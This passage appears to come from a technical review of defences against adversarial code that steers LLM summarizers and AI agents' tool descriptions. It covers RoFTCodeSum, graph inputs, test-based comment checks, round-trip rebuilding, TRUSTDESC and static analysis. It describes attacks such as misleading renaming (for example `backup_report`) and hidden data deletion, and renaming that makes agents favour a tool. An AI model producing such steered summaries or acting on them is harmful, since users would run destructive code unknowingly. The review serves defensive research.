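BLEU is also too crude for small score differences to show which summaries are better. After RoFTCodeSum training on dead code, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 23.78 on original functions and 24.11 with ten useless lines added, though the extra lines are unlikely to have made its summaries more accurate.

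RoFTCodeSum training may help larger models less. Zeng and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, without this training, on a sample from the same dataset. Replacing names lowered its Sentence-BERT similarity from 62.86 to 53.05. The same attack lowered the score of the small DeepSeek-Coder, after RoFTCodeSum training, from 61.87 to 53.12, so the trained small model roughly matched the much larger one. Nobody has shown that the training would improve the larger model.

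The tests used the same kinds of edit as the training. They used neutral placeholders instead of false names and did not search for damaging edits. Zeng and colleagues expect only partial protection against restructured code that the model has not seen. Relying less on names would not stop the altered vowel check either, because Bernstein and colleagues found that such attacks still work when every name is random.

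### Giving the model a graph of the program

Another approach gives the LLM the program's structure directly. Chen and colleagues convert each function into a graph whose connections show how statements nest, what order they can run in, and where each value goes. For `export_report`, the graph would connect the first query to `rows`, and `rows` to the command that writes the file. A trained module compresses the graph into 32 vectors and places them before the prompt. The LLM's weights stay the same.

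The team replaced function and variable names with random ones and had an LLM judge score the summaries out of 4. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Version | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.78 | 2.71 | −2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on text only | 2.83 | 2.40 | −15.2% |
| Graph written out as text in the prompt | 2.96 | 2.13 | −28.4% |
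| Graph supplied through the trained module | 3.23 | 3.22 | −0.3% |

The graph method lost 0.3% of its score, compared with 15.2% for the fine-tuned text-only model. But the model without fine-tuning also read only text, and it lost 2.5%. Most of the 15.2% therefore seems to come from fine-tuning, which probably taught the model to depend more on names. Having the graph did not by itself prevent a large loss, since the version that received the graph as text lost the most.

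This was random renaming, not an optimized attack. The graph's nodes also contain the text of the code, including its names, so false names would still reach the model. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an older graph network's score fell from 39.41 to 16.44 when ACCENT chose the names. That network has a different design, but its result shows that using a graph does not by itself protect a model from a search for damaging names.

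A graph of `export_report` would not make the deletion much clearer, because a Python parser treats the database command as an ordinary string. The model would still have to read the word `DELETE` inside that string.

The module slows summarization only slightly, from about 299 to 371 milliseconds per summary. Each pass through the training data took about two and a half times as long as in text-only fine-tuning.

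### Testing what a summary says

Checks outside the summarizer can work with any model. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) examined 540 comments that three LLMs wrote for Java methods. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement. The team tried nine automatic checks, including measuring word overlap and asking an LLM whether the comment matched the code, on 141 of GPT-3's comments. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest one.

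The team's alternative was to have an LLM write tests from each comment and run them. One comment described a method as raising an error if a certain number is not positive, but the method returns a "not a number" value instead. A test for that error fails and exposes the mistake. Tests written from accurate comments passed significantly more often than tests written from comments that misdescribed the code's behaviour.

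Tests cannot easily check claims about what a programmer intended. A test can also fail because the LLM wrote it badly, so a failure does not prove that the summary is wrong.

For `export_report`, this method should catch the invented encryption, because a test could open the file and find ordinary text. It would not catch the omission, because the only claim in "Writes the report rows to a file" is true.

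### Rebuilding the program from its summary

An omission might show up if another model tries to rebuild the program from the summary. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, give an LLM the summary and the function's first line, including its name and inputs. They run the original function $x$ and the rebuilt function $\hat x$ on a set of generated inputs $T$ and calculate

$$\text{correctness}=\frac{|\{t\in T: x(t)=\hat x(t)\}|}{|T|}$$

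This formula would miss the deletion in `export_report`. A function rebuilt from the incomplete summary would write the file and return nothing. The original also returns nothing, so the two outputs would match on every input. The check also has to compare the files and databases after both functions run, and at least one test database needs rows older than 30 days.

A low score doesn't always mean the summary is false. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024), an earlier work that uses the same idea, gives an example in which all three rebuilt programs were reasonable readings of their descriptions, but only one of them passed the test. One description said to "discard the oldest element", which could mean removing it from a list, but the original code only read the element.

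The function's name can also affect the result. If an attacker has renamed `export_report` to `backup_report`, the model that rebuilds the function is given the false name as well.

### How TRUSTDESC combines the checks

TRUSTDESC, the system that Ye and colleagues built to write tool descriptions for AI agents, combines static analysis with running the code. It has three stages:

1. **Find the relevant code.** A parser starts at the function that launches the tool and follows every call to other functions in the project. An LLM then examines each function alongside the places that call it, and removes code the tool can never reach.
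2. **Write a description.** The system deletes all comments and docstrings, cuts every name to 20 characters, and has an LLM remove promotional words such as "best" from names. Another prompt then produces a summary, a list of features and a description of the inputs.
3. **Test the description.** An LLM turns each testable statement into a task, and an agent carries it out with the real tool. An LLM judge reads the log and decides whether the statement was true. The system removes false statements and any that it can't test.

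In one case, the first draft said that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to formulas. The tool returned an error when the agent tried a formula without one, so the system replaced the claim with an instruction to include the sign.

Ye and colleagues tested the descriptions by giving an agent 208 tasks that together required 52 tools. The agent completed 175 tasks (84.1%) with the developers' descriptions and an average of 182.5 (87.7%) with TRUSTDESC's. This test measures how useful the descriptions are but not how complete, because an agent that has to export a report can succeed even if the description doesn't mention that old rows will disappear.

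Another test comes closer to measuring omissions. The team made worse copies of 12 tools and let an agent choose between each original and its copy, using TRUSTDESC's descriptions of both. The agent chose copies with one feature disabled 18.8% of the time. It chose copies with security checks removed 41.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. The descriptions may often have left out the security checks, or the agent may have given them little weight.

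Ye and colleagues tested the limits on names by having an LLM rename functions and variables over 15 rounds to make a tool more attractive. The agent chose the renamed tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend. They conclude that the system resists such attacks, but an attacker needs only one good round, and the best was 17 points above chance. That round could also have been luck. If each round had 48 choices (12 tools with four tasks each), at least one of the 15 would reach a rate that high about a tenth of the time even if the names had no effect.

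The attack also aimed to make tools sound better, not to hide what they do. The name `backup_report` has 13 characters and no promotional words, so it would probably pass both limits. The system has no comparable rule for strings in code that runs, such as misleading print statements.

Ye and colleagues assume that the source code is available, that other defences catch explicit instructions to the model, and that the tool contains no openly malicious behaviour, which they leave to malware scanners. A scanner might not flag a deletion that looks like routine housekeeping.

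### Which checks would find the missing deletion

Let $C$ be the set of claims in a summary and $B$ the set of things the program does that a reader needs to know. Testing the claims estimates

$$\frac{|C\cap B|}{|C|}$$

which is the share of the summary that is true. Finding omissions requires

$$\frac{|C\cap B|}{|B|}$$

which is the share of the behaviour that the summary covers. The incomplete summary of `export_report` scores 1/1 on the first measure and 1/2 on the second. Calculating the second requires a list of what the program does that doesn't come from the summary.

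One way to get that list is to run the function and compare everything before and after. Suppose `db` is a test database with one row from 10 days ago and one from 45 days ago:

```python
before = set(db.execute("SELECT id FROM report"))
export_report(db, path)
after = set(db.execute("SELECT id FROM report"))
deleted = before - after
```

The variable `deleted` will contain the older row. A person or a program can then see that the summary mentions no deletion.

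Static analysis can list a function's file writes, database changes and network use without running the code. A tool could search for the commands that do these things and read any database commands in strings. It would find `DELETE FROM report` regardless of the function's name or comments.

| Check on "Writes the report rows to a file" | Would it find the missing deletion? |
|---|---|
| Test each claim, as in TRUSTDESC's last stage | No, because the only claim is true |
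| Rebuild the function and compare return values | No, because both versions return nothing |
| Rebuild the function and compare databases | Yes, if a test includes rows older than 30 days |
| Run the function and compare its database before and after | Yes, if a test includes rows older than 30 days |
| List changes to files and databases by static analysis | Yes, if the tool can read the database command |

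TRUSTDESC could even remove a correct statement about the deletion. If its agent tested that statement on a database with only recent rows, no rows would disappear, and the judge might mark the statement as false.

Running code can miss real behaviour because it tests only the chosen inputs, while a simple list of commands from static analysis can report behaviour the program doesn't have because it includes branches that never run. If the altered vowel check controls an encryption step that never runs, the static list may include encryption, but a test would show that the file is readable. If the check controls the deletion instead, the list still includes the deletion.

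Static analysis also works poorly when a program builds a database command from pieces or calls a library whose code is missing. Symbolic execution, a more thorough method, works out which conditions lead to each branch, but Bernstein and colleagues warn that it is slow on large programs. Their own attack may be easier to check because it calls the altered routine with a fixed input, so a tool could run that routine alone and determine which branch follows.

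### Cost and code that cannot safely run

TRUSTDESC took an average of 25.7 seconds and $0.013 per tool with Gemini 3 Flash, and 97.3 seconds and $0.067 with GPT-5.2. Testing the descriptions accounted for about 70% of the time and cost. If ordinary functions took the same time and money as tools, checking 10,000 of them one at a time with Gemini 3 Flash would cost about $130 and take about 71 hours, though running checks in parallel would be faster.

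Setting up the tests can be harder than paying for them. *CodeTD* (2026), which presents a method for judging generated code before running it, notes that tests may be missing, incomplete, expensive or unsafe to run. Ye and colleagues had to drop 8 of the 20 tool servers they first selected because those servers were remote or required paid accounts.

A test can also cause the harm that the summary failed to mention. If an agent checked the claim "Writes the report rows to a file" by running the code on a company's live database, the code would delete the database's old rows. The test needs a disposable copy of the database and an environment that can't reach other systems. Suspected malware needs much stricter isolation, and decompiled code often won't compile, so an analyst may have to run the original executable.

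Even a safe test may never reach the important behaviour. If 2% of randomly generated databases contain rows older than 30 days, 20 tests have only a 33% chance of including such a database. A person who has read the `DELETE` command can create a suitable row, and a static tool could suggest one by extracting the 30-day condition. Conditions that depend on a remote server's reply or an unusually large table are harder to reproduce.

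For most programs, a long list of behaviours would include opening files and writing logs, which no short summary needs to mention. Someone has to decide in advance which effects matter, such as deleting data, sending it elsewhere or changing permissions. The summarizer could then print those effects beside its summary in fixed wording, without having an LLM rewrite them. For `export_report`, the reader would see "Deletes rows from the table report" even if the summary described only the file. No study covered here has measured how much such a list would reduce the harm from a steered summary.
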